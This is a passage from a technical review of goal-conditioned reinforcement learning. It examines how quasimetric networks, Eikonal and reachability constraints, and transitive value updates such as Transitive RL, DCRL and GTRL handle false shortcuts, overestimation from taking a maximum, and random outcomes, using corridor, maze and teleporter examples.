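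No test based on the triangle inequality alone could do better, because the new numbers are the true distances of a different corridor, one with a two-step passage from 0 to 10. Wang and colleagues' converse theorem guarantees that every quasimetric gives the true distances of some environment. To prove this for a quasimetric d, let the agent jump directly from any state s to any other state s′, and let the jump have length d(s,s′). By the triangle inequality, no sequence of jumps is shorter than the direct one, so the shortest distance from s to g is exactly d(s,g). A set of estimates without violations therefore correctly describes some environment, and only information about the agent's actual environment can show whether the estimates are correct there.

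A network can also pass the triangle check by making all its distances too long. Gilbert and Jain note that adding a large enough constant to every distance turns any table into a metric, because the constant is added twice to the detour and only once to the direct trip. In the corridor with the false shortcut, the largest violation is 6. Adding 6 to every estimate between different states removes all the violations and raises the false estimate to 8, while a correct one would become 16. A greedy agent heading for state 10 still turns back at state 1, because the estimate from state 0 (8) is lower than the one from state 2 (14).

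A low violation rate in a trained agent is not strong evidence of accuracy either. Gilbert and Jain calculate that if distances are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, only one triangle inequality in six fails on average, even though such distances contain no information about any environment.

### What recordings can refute

Recorded trajectories contain information about the real environment, but they mostly give upper limits on distances. In *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, Bai and Xiong (2026) train a planner on the number of steps between states in recordings. They point out that the length of a recorded segment is an upper limit on the shortest distance, and equals it only if the segment is a shortest path. This limit assumes deterministic outcomes, because when outcomes are random, a lucky recording can be shorter than the average trip.

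In the corridor, a recording of a wandering 14-step path from 0 to 10 refutes an estimate of 30. It also refutes the table with 6 added everywhere, since any recorded step between neighbours shows that their distance is 1, not 7. It does not refute the estimate of 2. A two-step recording from 0 to 10 would confirm that estimate, but the absence of one proves nothing, because the agent that made the recordings may never have tried. Recordings also cannot refute the estimates that are too short in the repaired table, because no possible recording is shorter than those estimates.

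Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent able to act should try to travel between two states when their estimated distance is small but it has never observed a short path between them. An offline agent can't do this, so its designers have to get the missing lower limits on distance from assumptions. Bai and Xiong penalise small estimates between states from different trajectories, on the guess that such states are usually far apart. They acknowledge that the guess is sometimes wrong, because different trajectories can share reachable states. Stitching also depends on pairs from different trajectories, so raising their estimated distances can remove real connections along with false ones.

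### Lower limits from landmarks

The triangle inequality can also give a lower limit. For any landmark L, the distance from L to g is at most the distance from L to s plus the distance from s to g. Rearranging gives the reverse inequality,

d(s,g) ≥ d(L,g) − d(L,s).

With the landmark at the other end of the trips, the corresponding limit is d(s,g) ≥ d(s,L) − d(g,L).

In the corridor, state 1 can serve as the landmark. It is 9 steps from state 10 and 1 step from state 0, so the distance from 0 to 10 must be at least 8, which refutes the estimate of 2. States 2 and 3 give lower limits of 6 and 4, and states 9, 8 and 7 give the same three limits through the second formula. These six limits are the earlier six violations, rearranged. A lower limit of 10 would require a landmark behind state 0, from which the route to 10 passes through 0, but the corridor ends at state 0.

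The resulting lower limit is guaranteed only if the value used for d(L,g) is not too long and the value used for d(L,s) is not too short. A recording from L to s meets the second requirement because its length is an upper limit on d(L,s). But the first requires a lower limit on d(L,g), which recordings do not provide. Suppose the only recording from state 1 to state 10 follows an indirect path of 40 steps. Using 40 as the distance would give a false lower limit of 39 from state 0 to state 10, which would rule out the correct estimate of 10.

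So at least one trusted lower limit has to come from elsewhere, such as a map of the maze or an exhaustive search outward from the landmark. A robot's top speed also gives one, since a robot that moves at most half a metre per step needs at least 20 steps to cover 10 metres. The limit from speed is little help for two states on opposite sides of a thin wall, where false shortcuts are especially likely.

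Gilbert and Jain use the same rearrangement to repair distances that are too short. Whenever a triple violates the inequality, their algorithm raises one leg to the direct distance minus the other leg. The output always obeys the inequality, but if the algorithm raises a leg that was already correct, it can create new violations elsewhere and then raise more correct distances.

Wang and colleagues also use the reverse inequality, but to limit the effect of errors in a model that predicts the next state. If the learned distance between the predicted and actual next states is at most δ in both directions, the estimated distances from these two states to any goal differ by at most δ. Both estimates could still be far from the true distances.

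### Comparison with Bellman error

Value-based agents already have another consistency check, the Bellman equation, which holds when a value equals the target that training moves it towards. The Bellman error is the difference between the two. For undiscounted distances, the equation holds when d(s,g) equals 1 plus the smallest distance to g from any state the agent can reach in one step.

When applied to every state and action, this check can catch false shortcuts that the triangle inequality misses. If the equation holds everywhere, then from any state some real action leads to a state whose estimate is exactly one lower. Only the goal has an estimate of zero, so an agent that keeps taking such actions reaches it in the estimated number of steps. In the corridor where shortest sums have replaced all the estimates, the equation fails at state 0. For goal 10, the agent there can step to state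 1, where the estimate is 3, or push against the wall and stay at state 0, where the estimate is 2. The equation requires an estimate of at least 3 at state 0. It also fails there for goals 7, 8 and 9, and holds everywhere else.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger et al., 2022) examines Bellman error as a check on the estimated value of a fixed policy. If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action, the values are correct. But a small Bellman error can still accompany a large value error, because value errors in successive states can partly cancel when the Bellman error is computed. At γ = 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

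Zero Bellman error on incomplete data doesn't show that a value function is accurate. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if the policy can reach a state-action pair missing from the data, some value function fits every recorded step exactly and is still wrong by any chosen amount. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through an engine-replacement problem with two states and two actions, where the data cover three of the four state-action pairs. Setting the missing value 10 too high and solving the Bellman equations for the other three leaves no Bellman error on the data beyond rounding, but those three values are wrong by 7.4 to 9.0. The largest correct value is only 5.3.

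The corridor has the same weakness. Suppose the recordings contain every possible step from states 1 to 10, but every trajectory that reaches state 0 ends there. The Bellman equation failed in four cases, all at state 0, and the data now contain no steps from that state to reveal them. Ten of the repaired table's 110 distances are still too short, even though the table has no triangle violations, exceeds no upper limit from the recordings and has zero Bellman error on every recorded step.

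## Networks that cannot violate the triangle inequality

A quasimetric network obeys the triangle inequality whatever its weights are, so checking its outputs for violations cannot reveal an error. Any protection against false shortcuts has to come from how the built-in inequality affects the estimates during training.

### An encoder and a distance head

The network has an encoder, which turns each state separately into a list of numbers called its embedding, and a distance head, which computes a distance from two embeddings. If the head's formula is a quasimetric on embeddings, the whole network is a quasimetric on states, because each state has the same embedding in every distance that involves it. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) uses this design to drop the triangle constraint from its training problem, where it took the most computation to enforce.

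The oldest heads in common use are the Deep Norm and Wide Norm from *An Inductive Bias for Distances*. They subtract one embedding from the other and measure the difference with a learned norm that can depend on direction. The Poisson quasimetric embedding came in 2022. For embeddings u and v, it adds up terms of the form

α(1 − exp(−Σ_j (u_j − v_j)₊)),

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each term levels off at α, so the training signal for distant states almost disappears.

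The metric residual network of Liu and colleagues adds a symmetric part and a directional part:

d(x,y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ + max_i (h_i(x) − h_i(y))₊.

Here φ and h are learned functions, and the directional part lets the distance from x to y be longer than the distance back. In *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, Wang and Isola (2022) point out that the original formulation squared the symmetric part, which breaks the inequality. For three points spaced 1 apart on a line, the squared distance between the endpoints is 4, which exceeds the sum of 2 for the two legs. They also found that the original Deep Norm can return negative distances, and that fixing each flaw improved the results.

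The guarantee also depends on how the agent uses the network. To score actions, Liu and colleagues encode the current state and action with one network, and the current state and goal with another. The goal's embedding therefore depends on the current state. In a detour through a state w, the first leg ends at a different embedding of w from the one where the second leg starts, so the estimated distances between states can violate the triangle inequality even though distances between embeddings satisfy it.

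Wang and Isola's interval quasimetric embedding (IQE) has a simpler head. In its basic form,

d(u,v) = total length of the union of the intervals [u_j, max(u_j, v_j)].

Only coordinates that increase from u to v contribute intervals, and overlapping parts of these intervals count once. For example, three states could have the embeddings a = (0, 5), b = (3, 4) and c = (5, 6).

- From a to b, the first coordinate covers 0 to 3 and the second decreases, so the distance is 3.
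- From b to a, only the second coordinate increases, from 4 to 5, so the distance is 1.
- From b to c, the intervals are 3 to 5 and 4 to 6. Together they cover 3 to 6, so the distance is 3, not 4.
- From a to c, the intervals are 0 to 5 and 5 to 6, so the distance is 6.

The detour from a through b to c is also 6 steps long, so its slack is zero. The slack can't be negative for any choice of numbers, because any point between a_j and c_j is either at or below b_j, which puts it in the interval from a to b, or above b_j, which puts it in the interval from b to c. The two legs therefore cover every stretch that the direct trip covers. A full network computes many such lengths and either adds them (IQE-sum) or mixes their mean and maximum (IQE-maxmean).

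With a suitable encoder, IQE-maxmean can represent any quasimetric on a finite set of states exactly. The encoder only has to list each state's distance to every state z, since

d(x,y) = max_z (d(x,z) − d(y,z))₊.

This is the landmark formula with every state serving as a landmark. The drawback of this flexibility is that every consistent table of distances is correct for some environment, so an IQE can represent the folded corridor with a false two-step passage as easily as the real corridor. Training determines whether it learns the false passage.

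### What a plain network can get wrong

Wang and Isola (2022), in *On the Learning and Learnability of Quasimetrics*, proved that a common class of learning algorithms fails to learn a quasimetric consistent with its training data. This class includes unconstrained multilayer perceptrons, the standard networks that take both states as one input and output a number. Such a network may fit the training distances poorly or violate the triangle inequality, and the violations can be arbitrarily large. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't give the violation rate of a typical trained agent.

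Suppose training sets the targets d(s,w) = 1 and d(w,g) = 1 but never includes the pair (s,g). A quasimetric network that fits both targets must output at most 2 for d(s,g), while a plain network that fits them could still output 500.

To rule out a false shortcut, the network would need the lower bounds on distance that landmarks give. These bounds depend on correct long distances, which recordings rarely contain.

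Wang and Isola's web experiment does supply correct long distances. They trained networks to predict the number of links from one page to another, using 2.5 million pairs from a graph of 685,230 pages. On new pairs with a connecting path, the best plain network was off by 2.1 links on average and IQE-sum by 1.3. On pairs with no connecting path, where the estimate should be large, the plain network's average estimate was 60 and IQE-sum's was 118.

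They also tried to teach the plain network the inequality by penalising violations in random triples. The average error on connected pairs went from 2.1 to 2.2 links, and the average estimate for unconnected pairs rose only from 60 to 61. This is probably partly because a random triple almost never contains any particular wrong estimate. Even enforcing the inequality doesn't guarantee accuracy. The corrected metric residual network, which cannot violate it, was off by 2.5 links.

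### Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning

An agent has no table of true distances to copy. Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning (QRL), the method of Wang and colleagues, works from recorded steps alone. With a cost of 1 per step, it trains a quasimetric network d to

maximise the average of d(s,g) over random states s and goals g,

while keeping the average of (d(s,s′) − 1)₊² over recorded steps from s to s′ at or below ε².

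Each training update samples recorded steps and penalises any learned distance above 1 between a step's start and end states. It also samples random pairs of states and pushes them apart. By the triangle inequality, if a path of k recorded steps leads from s to g and each step has a distance of at most 1, d(s,g) cannot exceed k. The largest possible d(s,g) is therefore the length of the shortest path from s to g through recorded steps.

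Wang and colleagues compare this to two objects joined by several chains. When someone pulls the objects apart, the shortest chain goes taut first, and the distance then equals its length. The comparison requires links that do not stretch, which correspond to the recorded steps, and a space that obeys the triangle inequality.

QRL also avoids the upward bias that Q-learning gets from taking the highest value estimate among the next actions. It instead pushes random pairs towards longer distances, which correspond to lower values.

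### What the recovery theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that QRL recovers the true distances under ideal conditions, where outcomes are deterministic, the data cover the transitions and the state-goal pairs, every recorded step satisfies its limit, and the optimisation ranges over all quasimetrics. In their proof, the limits and the triangle inequality keep every estimate at or below the true distance. The true distances also meet all the constraints, so the average estimate is largest when the estimates equal the true distances for almost every sampled pair.

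A second theorem covers networks that can approximate any quasimetric closely and may exceed each recorded cost by up to ε. It also requires a compact set of states and a continuous optimal value. The share of sampled pairs whose estimate is more than δ steps below (1 + ε) times the true distance is then at most

(ε/δ) × (average true distance).

This limits the number of false shortcuts. With ε = 0.01 and an average true distance of 100 steps, at most 5% of pairs can have their distance underestimated by more than 20 steps. For a graph planner that uses 16 million pairs, that is up to 800,000. The theorem does not identify these pairs, and a planner searching for short paths favors them.

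In practice, QRL is looser than the theorem. It limits the average squared excess instead of the excess at every step, and sets ε to 0.25. It also weakens the push on pairs that are already far apart. Under the default formula, a pair at distance 2 gets 99% of the full push, a pair at 500 gets half, and a pair at 1,000 gets less than 1%. A short estimate that should be long therefore gets nearly the full push, but the push fades before distances reach the 3,000 steps of the longest maze tasks.

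### What QRL does to a false shortcut

The effect on a false shortcut depends on whether a recorded step supports it. The explanation below is an inference from the objective for an ideal network, not a measured result.

Suppose the recordings of the folded corridor contain only steps between neighbouring states, and the network initially estimates the distance from state 0 to state 10 as 2. No recorded step limits that distance directly, and the path along the corridor limits it only to at most 10. Training pushes the average distance up, so it should raise the estimate to 10 and remove the shortcut.

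A real encoder may not separate states 0 and 10 that far, because their coordinates are almost the same and it would have to give very different embeddings to very similar inputs. If the two states produce identical images, they get the same embedding and their distance is zero. QRL would also push apart two states that are close if no recording connects them, because it cannot distinguish a missing recording from a wall.

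A simulator glitch, or a file that joins the end of one trajectory to the start of the next, could add a false step to the recordings, from state 0 to state 10 with a cost of 1. If d cannot exceed the recorded cost of any step, d(0,10) can be at most 1, and the triangle inequality spreads the error to other pairs of states. Every trip to a state at least six places further along the corridor now has a shorter route through the false step. Fifteen of the 110 estimates become too short, by a total of 55 steps. Bellman updates run to convergence on the same recordings would spread the error in the same way.

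Lucky outcomes have a similar effect. If a jump across a gap succeeds one time in ten and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, crossing takes ten steps on average, but one recorded success still limits the distance to at most 1.

The looser constraint in the working version changes this when the false step is rare in the data. Suppose the data contain each of the 20 steps between neighbours 1,000 times and the false step once. Lengthening the false step from 1 to 10 would use only about 6% of the total squared excess that ε = 0.25 allows, so at an ideal optimum the false step is lengthened and the shortcut almost disappears. If the false step occurs 100 times, using the entire allowance would lengthen it by only 3.5 steps, so the shortcut remains.

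This suggests checking how far each learned distance departs from the recorded cost once triangle violations are impossible. In the example with a single false recording, that step has a recorded cost of 1 and a learned distance of 10 or more, while the learned distances for ordinary steps exceed their recorded costs by only a fraction of a step. The large gap identifies the bad recording, but it would also appear for a real passage that the data contain only once, so someone still has to find out which it is. The check also misses a false shortcut that no recording supports and that the encoder failed to remove, because an estimate that is too short does not exceed any recorded cost.

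### MountainCar, where the true distances are known

Wang and colleagues tested QRL on MountainCar, a simulated car that has to reach the top of a hill. They divided position and velocity into 160 bins each, which gives 25,600 states and makes it possible to compute the true distances. The data were about 200,000 steps of random driving. Each score averages over all 25,600 starting states with a limit of 200 steps, on a scale where a planner with full knowledge of the environment gets 100.

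| Method, trained for many goals | Top of the hill | Nine other goals |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with relabelled goals | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| The same with a quasimetric network | 96.3 | 85.5 |
| QRL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| QRL's objective with a symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Contrastive learning | 83.9 | 53.8 |
| The same with a quasimetric network | 83.9 | 72.3 |
| Planner limited to recorded steps | 69.2 | 75.9 |

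On the nine goals, the quasimetric network raised Q-learning's score from 22.1 to 85.5, and QRL's own objective added almost nothing. Plots of the learned values show that QRL reproduced the true distances closely, while Q-learning with a quasimetric network missed the finer detail. That detail had little effect on which action looked best, at least in this environment.

The triangle inequality may not account for all of the jump from 22.1 to 85.5, because the quasimetric version of Q-learning also had a learned model that predicts the next embedding, with its own training loss. The symmetric distance also obeys the triangle inequality, but it scored 12 points below QRL. A symmetric distance has to give the trips in both directions the same length, even though a car rolling downhill cannot return the way it came.

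QRL also scored almost 10 points higher than the planner that used only recorded steps, so its network must have learned useful connections that no recording contained. A method that removed every unrecorded connection to prevent false shortcuts would lose these gains.

### Failure on the Fetch tasks

The same combination did badly on the Fetch tasks, in which a simulated robot arm reaches for a point, pushes an object or slides it to a target. Here the agent collects its own data, and because its actions are continuous, it needs an actor-critic method such as DDPG, which trains a policy (the actor) alongside the value function (the critic). Wang and colleagues tried both IQE and the metric residual network as DDPG's quasimetric critic. These agents learned even the reaching task more slowly than any others and were generally among the worst. When the agents received the simulator's state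 instead of images, only QRL and contrastive learning made progress on pushing and sliding. QRL needed about a fifth as much data as contrastive learning to reach the same level on pushing.

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that DDPG's critic learns the values of the current policy, which may not form a quasimetric while the policy is still flawed. In that case, a network that can only represent quasimetrics cannot fit its training targets. On MountainCar, Q-learning compares only three actions and needs no separate policy network.

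The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Liu and colleagues had reported that DDPG learned faster with the metric residual network on 12 benchmark environments. Wang and colleagues copied that design, apparently including the separate encoders that already allow violations between states. One difference is that Wang and colleagues withheld the reward function and counted a relabelled goal as reached only if the state matched it exactly. They also tried the stricter design that had worked on MountainCar, and it did extremely poorly on Fetch, which fits their explanation better.

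### Separating the network from the objective

None of these scores shows whether a quasimetric network contains fewer false shortcuts. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, which plots learned values over a large ant maze whose data require stitching. The paper compares QRL with GCIVL, which trains a value function by the same kind of regression as HIQL but uses a single policy. With a plain network, GCIVL gave high values to states that were near the goal in a straight line but on the far side of a wall. These false shortcuts, which are of the folded-corridor kind, did not appear in QRL's plot.

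Kang and colleagues then swapped the networks. GCIVL with IQE showed much less leakage through the walls, and QRL with a plain network failed to learn usable values. They conclude that QRL's advantage comes from its network, not its objective. QRL's failure with a plain network is unsurprising, though, because without the triangle inequality, the limits on single steps don't constrain the estimates for distant pairs, and the objective can push those estimates up freely.

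The advantage did not carry over to robot manipulation. QRL succeeded in 5% of attempts at moving a single cube, against 53% for GCIVL with a plain network. Giving GCIVL an IQE tended to lower performance on these tasks, but did not cause a collapse like QRL's. Kang and colleagues give much the same reason as Wang and colleagues did for Fetch, which is that a network's values need not be quasimetric before they reach the optimum.

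The results with their own network suggest that the triangle inequality may not be essential. This network sets V(s,g) to minus the straight-line distance between two embeddings, but it encodes states and goals separately, so violations are possible. It did better than IQE on the four datasets where they compared networks for GCIVL. In a two-level agent on a task with drawers, windows and a cube, it reached 88%, while the versions with IQE and with the metric residual network stayed below 20%. So some of IQE's benefit in mazes may come from comparing embeddings rather than from the inequality. The plots aren't enough to tell, because they show values for only one goal in one maze and don't count wrong distances.

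### Eikonal constraints

Later revisions of QRL keep the quasimetric network and change the local information it receives. Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning*, object that QRL's limits act only along recorded steps, so how distances change between those steps depends on how the network generalizes.

They derive a replacement from the triangle inequality. If the agent moves from s to s′ in a short time Δt, then d(s,g) ≤ Δt + d(s′,g). For the best possible move this becomes an equality, so the distance to the goal falls by one unit per unit of time. If the agent can also move at unit speed in every direction, the best move is straight down the slope of d, and the slope must satisfy

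‖∇_s d(s,g)‖ = 1.

This is the Eikonal equation. Training can enforce it at any sampled state and goal, without needing a recorded step there.

Giammarino and Qureshi prove a recovery theorem similar to QRL's, but only for a convex region in which the agent moves freely at unit speed. Such a region has no walls to go around, and the true distance between two points is the straight line, so the theorem does not cover the case where false shortcuts matter most. The condition could even create a false shortcut if it also held inside a thin wall. The distance to a goal could then change across the wall by no more than the wall's thickness, and states 0 and 10 of the folded corridor would have to be close. Giammarino and Qureshi sample only states that the agent can occupy, so the learned distance can still change steeply inside the wall.

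In the mazes with a rolling point, where the assumption of free movement fits well, agents with the Eikonal condition collided with walls much less. In the giant maze with stitch data, the Eikonal agent was in contact with a wall for 19% of time steps, compared with 61% for QRL. An agent may push against a wall because it is following a false shortcut through it or because it steers badly. The Eikonal agent also had a two-level policy and QRL did not, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the condition.

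The ant fits the assumption poorly because its legs make and break contact with the ground. In the giant ant maze with stitch data, QRL and its Eikonal version both scored zero. To address this, Giammarino and Qureshi built a two-level agent, Eik-HiQRL, which uses a quasimetric network only for the ant's position in the maze and an ordinary value function for the legs. It reached 47%.

### Finite-time reachability

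In *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026) accept the complaint about sparse recorded steps but object to the Eikonal version, because few robots move equally well in every direction and the Eikonal condition doesn't include where the walls are.

A car cannot move sideways, but it can turn, drive forward, turn back and reverse, and end up slightly to one side. A condition based on the directions available at one instant misses that movement. The method ReQRL therefore considers what the agent can do in k steps. It fits a linear model to the recorded steps and estimates the set of displacements reachable in that time. Training then requires the largest predicted drop in distance over that set to equal 1, with distances measured in units of k steps.

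ReQRL handles walls with a separate condition. It estimates the edge of the open area from the positions in the data and, near that edge, penalises any distance estimate that decreases toward the wall. In the folded corridor, this would act directly on the false shortcut from state 0 to state 10, since the estimated distance to state 10 must no longer shrink as the agent presses against the wall. The condition constrains only the slope at the edge, so it does not by itself determine the distance to the other side.

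Yamada and colleagues compared ReQRL with Eik-HiQRL using the same network designs and mostly matched settings. In the giant ant maze with stitch data, success rose from 41% to 67%, and the share of time spent touching walls fell from 7% to 4%. The difference was larger in a medium maze with exploratory data, where success rose from 45% to 97% and wall contact fell from 13% to 1%. In a giant maze with a simulated car and stitch data, success rose from 5% to 45%. These comparisons change the reachable set and the wall condition together, so they don't show how much each contributes.

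Recordings usually give no reason to believe that two nearby positions are far apart in travel distance. The wall condition supplies one by assuming that places absent from the data are closed. If the recordings never crossed an open doorway, ReQRL could treat the doorway as a wall.

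## Training updates that join short distances into long ones

A quasimetric network enforces the triangle inequality through its architecture, but an ordinary network can learn it from a training rule called a transitive update. Whenever the estimated distance through an intermediate state is shorter than the direct estimate, the update lowers the direct estimate to match. It resolves every triangle violation this way, but this is correct only if the direct estimate was too long. If the estimate for one leg of the detour was too short, the update spreads that error to the direct estimate.

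### Origins in shortest-path algorithms

The idea is as old as goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, used relaxation, a standard technique that replaces a distance with a sum of other distances whenever the sum is shorter, and repeats until no shorter sums remain. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *Floyd-Warshall Reinforcement Learning*, independently developed a similar method. They named it after the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a graph.

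They aimed to stitch together recorded trajectories that pass through a common state. In grid worlds small enough to store every value in a table, their agent earned twice the median reward of the next best method.

Park, Oberai and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive RL*, write the update for values as

V(s,g) ← 1 if s = g,

V(s,g) ← γ if a single action leads from s to g,

V(s,g) ← max over w of V(s,w)V(w,g) otherwise.

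Maximizing the product of values minimizes the sum of distances. Repeated updates converge to the true distances if outcomes are deterministic, the table contains every possible single step, and all other values start at zero (an infinite distance).

The starting values matter because the update cannot lower a value. The middle state w can be s itself, and V(s,s) = 1, so the maximum is at least the old value. This is why the false shortcut in the folded corridor survived when shortest sums replaced every estimate.

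Bellman updates would remove the error, provided the data include transitions from state 0. The estimated distance from state 0 to state 10 rises by one step each round, and after eight rounds every estimate for goal 10 is correct.

### Fewer rounds for distant goals

The main argument for the transitive update is speed. The first round covers distances up to 2 steps, the second up to 4, and the nth up to 2^n. A goal 3,000 steps away takes 12 rounds, while updates that pass information back one step at a time take about 3,000. Fewer rounds also leave fewer chances to add errors, because each training target is itself an estimate.

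This count assumes that every trip splits in half, but practical versions split at a random point. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025) prove in an earlier version of *Transitive RL* that, with random splits, the expected number of rounds for a trip of T steps is at most log T / log(4/3). For 3,000 steps, this bound is about 28 rounds.

However, using fewer rounds does not reduce the error proportionally, because a 3,000-step estimate is still the sum of 3,000 single steps, no matter how the rule groups them. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) derives upper limits on the total error for a chain of updates and for a balanced tree of splits. Without selection, both limits grow in proportion to the distance. The tree helps when training time is limited, because information about real steps reaches the long distances after fewer rounds.

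Stitching also follows from the rule, since w can be any state where two trajectories meet. One-step updates can stitch too if training includes goals from other trajectories, but the information has to pass back through every step in between.

### How the maximum selects errors

The maximum over w becomes a problem with a neural network. Park and colleagues warn that if the network overvalues even one middle state, the maximum is likely to pick it. This is the optimizer's curse again, and each round of updates passes the overestimate to the next.

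Suppose each round compares ten middle states that all lie on a shortest route, and the sums through them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 steps. By Smith and Winkler's figure for ten equal options, the smallest sum is about 3.1 steps too short on average. The next round adds two such estimates, doubling the shortfall to 6.2 steps, and picking the smallest sum again increases it to 9.2. If the errors are the same size in every round, five rounds starting from exact 10-step estimates produce an estimate of about 225 steps for a true distance of 320.

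Park and colleagues tested a hard maximum on simulated robots, taking the best of eight states drawn at random from the data. On average, it succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on each of three long tasks and in 9% on ten standard OGBench tasks. A method that trains a second network to propose the best middle state did about as badly. These scores don't prove that overestimation caused the failures. Eight random states will seldom include one that lies between the start and the goal, so the hard maximum may have had no good detours to choose from.

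### Transitive RL

Transitive RL, Park and colleagues' own method, restricts the update in two ways. It trains only on pairs of states from the same trajectory and draws w from the states recorded between them. It also replaces the maximum with an expectile loss, which penalises an estimate more for falling below its target than for exceeding it. At their setting of 0.7, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. If half the targets for a pair are 0.6 and half are 0.8, ordinary regression gives 0.70, a maximum gives 0.80 and the expectile gives 0.74.

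The first restriction removes much of the stitching that made the rule attractive. Transitive RL can still shorten a distance when another trajectory got from s to w faster. But Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *GTRL* that a pair never gets a training target unless some trajectory visits both states in the right order. Without a target, the pair's estimate depends entirely on how the network generalises from other pairs. If no recording of the folded corridor runs from state 0 to state 10, nothing in the loss corrects the false shortcut between them. The loss also never uses that estimate as a leg, so the error does not spread through the targets.

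The three long tasks are a giant maze for a humanoid and two puzzles in which a robot arm presses buttons. Each dataset contains a billion steps. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Training rule | Humanoid, giant maze | 4×5 puzzle | 4×6 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step updates | 3 | 19 | 13 |
| Regression on recorded trip lengths | 79 | 47 | 37 |
| Hard maximum over random states | 2 | 0 | 0 |
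| Transitive RL | 79 | 97 | 51 |

QRL scored 3% in the maze and zero on both puzzles. Transitive RL also matched updates that jump n steps at a time, even when Park and colleagues picked the best n for each task. In the maze, though, joining distances did no better than copying the lengths of recorded trips. On the ten standard tasks, Transitive RL averaged 55% and GCIQL 54%.

The ablations support the restriction on middle states. Drawing them from the whole dataset made performance much worse on all three tasks tested. The expectile had a less consistent effect, since ordinary regression worked well in a medium humanoid maze and on a task with drawers and windows, but poorly in the giant maze.

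### Errors measured on a combination lock

Jeon and Lee measured errors on a simulated combination lock because success rates do not show whether selection distorts the distances, and nobody has exact distances for these robot tasks. The lock is a line of 256 to 2,048 states. In each state, one action moves the agent a step forward and the other sends it back to the start. The true distance from s to a later state g is g − s. Every state in between is an equally good middle state, so an update that favours high values can only favour errors.

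For pairs at least half the line apart, the 0.7 expectile gave larger errors than ordinary regression when the rest of the training was the same. Both versions also used updates that jump 64 steps at a time, and Transitive RL without these jumps had the largest errors. Jeon and Lee report absolute errors, so the result shows that selection makes distances less accurate but not how many became too short.

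DCRL (Divide-and-Conquer RL) repeatedly halves a recorded segment until only single steps are left. It trains on the single steps first, then on two-step pieces, and so on up to the whole segment. The target for each longer piece is the product of the values of its two halves, and the cut fixes the middle state. If the values of the halves are right, the target matches the recorded length, which in a deterministic environment is never shorter than the true distance. A second loss, used to find faster routes across trajectories, does favour high values.

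DCRL's errors barely changed as the line got longer. When Jeon and Lee trained the same pieces in random order, the average error on the longest line rose to 9.1 steps, about the same as with 64-step updates alone. The error rose because estimates of long distances were trained on estimates of short ones that were still wrong.

On robot tasks, training order also seemed to matter more than selection. Choosing the best of ten middle states instead of the midpoint lowered DCRL's average success on ten OGBench tasks from 68% to 62%. Training the longest pieces first lowered its success in the giant humanoid maze from 93% to 18%. Replacing the expectile with ordinary regression did not consistently help Transitive RL on the benchmarks, even though it had reduced the errors on the lock.

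### Random outcomes and the luckiest route

Both Transitive RL and DCRL assume that an action always has the same outcome. Chowdhury and colleagues work out what the transitive update learns when it does not. Draw an arrow from s to s′ whenever some action can lead from s to s′, however unlikely that is, and let d_G(s,g) be the smallest number of arrows from s to g. If the data contain every possible step, the update converges to

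V(s,g) = γ^(d_G(s,g)).

This is the value of going from s to g when every random outcome favors the agent. It is never below the true optimal value, and the two are equal only if some policy is certain to reach g in exactly d_G(s,g) steps.

More data does not close the gap, since the proof already assumes that no step is missing. Extra data could even widen the gap by adding rare lucky steps.

The update introduces an error when it assigns the value γ to every recorded step, as if the agent could make that transition at will. Dhiman and colleagues' algorithm similarly stores the reward of each observed step as the value of reaching the next state, even in a grid world where wind sometimes blows the agent off course. Joining the distances does not cause the error, because optimal values obey the triangle inequality even when outcomes are random.

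Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a teleporter. From state s, the only action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. The goal g is one step from A and ten steps from B, and the agent can't return to s. The luckiest route takes two steps, so at γ = 0.99 the update learns a value of 0.99² = 0.980. The true value is the average over both outcomes,

½ × 0.99² + ½ × 0.99¹¹ = 0.938,

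which corresponds to 6.4 steps.

No triangle test can detect this error, because the learned distances and the true distances both satisfy the triangle inequality. The learned distances satisfy it because they are shortest-path lengths on the graph of arrows. The detour through A is 1 + 1 = 2 steps long, the same as the direct estimate, and the detour through B is 11 steps long.

The error is much larger for a planner that uses A as a waypoint. The update puts A one step from s, but the agent reaches A in one step only half the time and otherwise never reaches it. The true value is 0.495, which corresponds to 70 steps.

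Transitive RL's expectile reduces the error for g but not for A. If recordings through A and through B count equally in training, the estimate for the trip from s to g settles at 0.955, or 4.6 steps. The trip from s to A occurs only in recordings that went to A, so every target for it is 0.99 and the estimate stays at one step. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, discuss the same bias in training on hindsight goals generally. They prove that such training is unbiased when outcomes are deterministic, but it can overestimate the value of trips that depend on chance.

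A Bellman check that averages over outcomes would expose the mistake. The values of A and B for goal g are 0.990 and 0.904, and their discounted average is 0.938, well below the 0.980 stored at s.

### GTRL's one-step correction

GTRL (Grounded Transitive RL) adds this average to the training. For a recorded step from s to s′, the one-step target is γ times the value of taking the recorded next action at s′, for the same goal. GTRL draws half the goals from the whole dataset, regardless of where the step led, and ordinary regression averages the targets for each goal. In the teleporter example with A as the goal, a step to A gives a target of 0.99 and a step to B gives 0, so the average is 0.495, the correct value. Drawing goals this way also provides targets for pairs that no trajectory connects.

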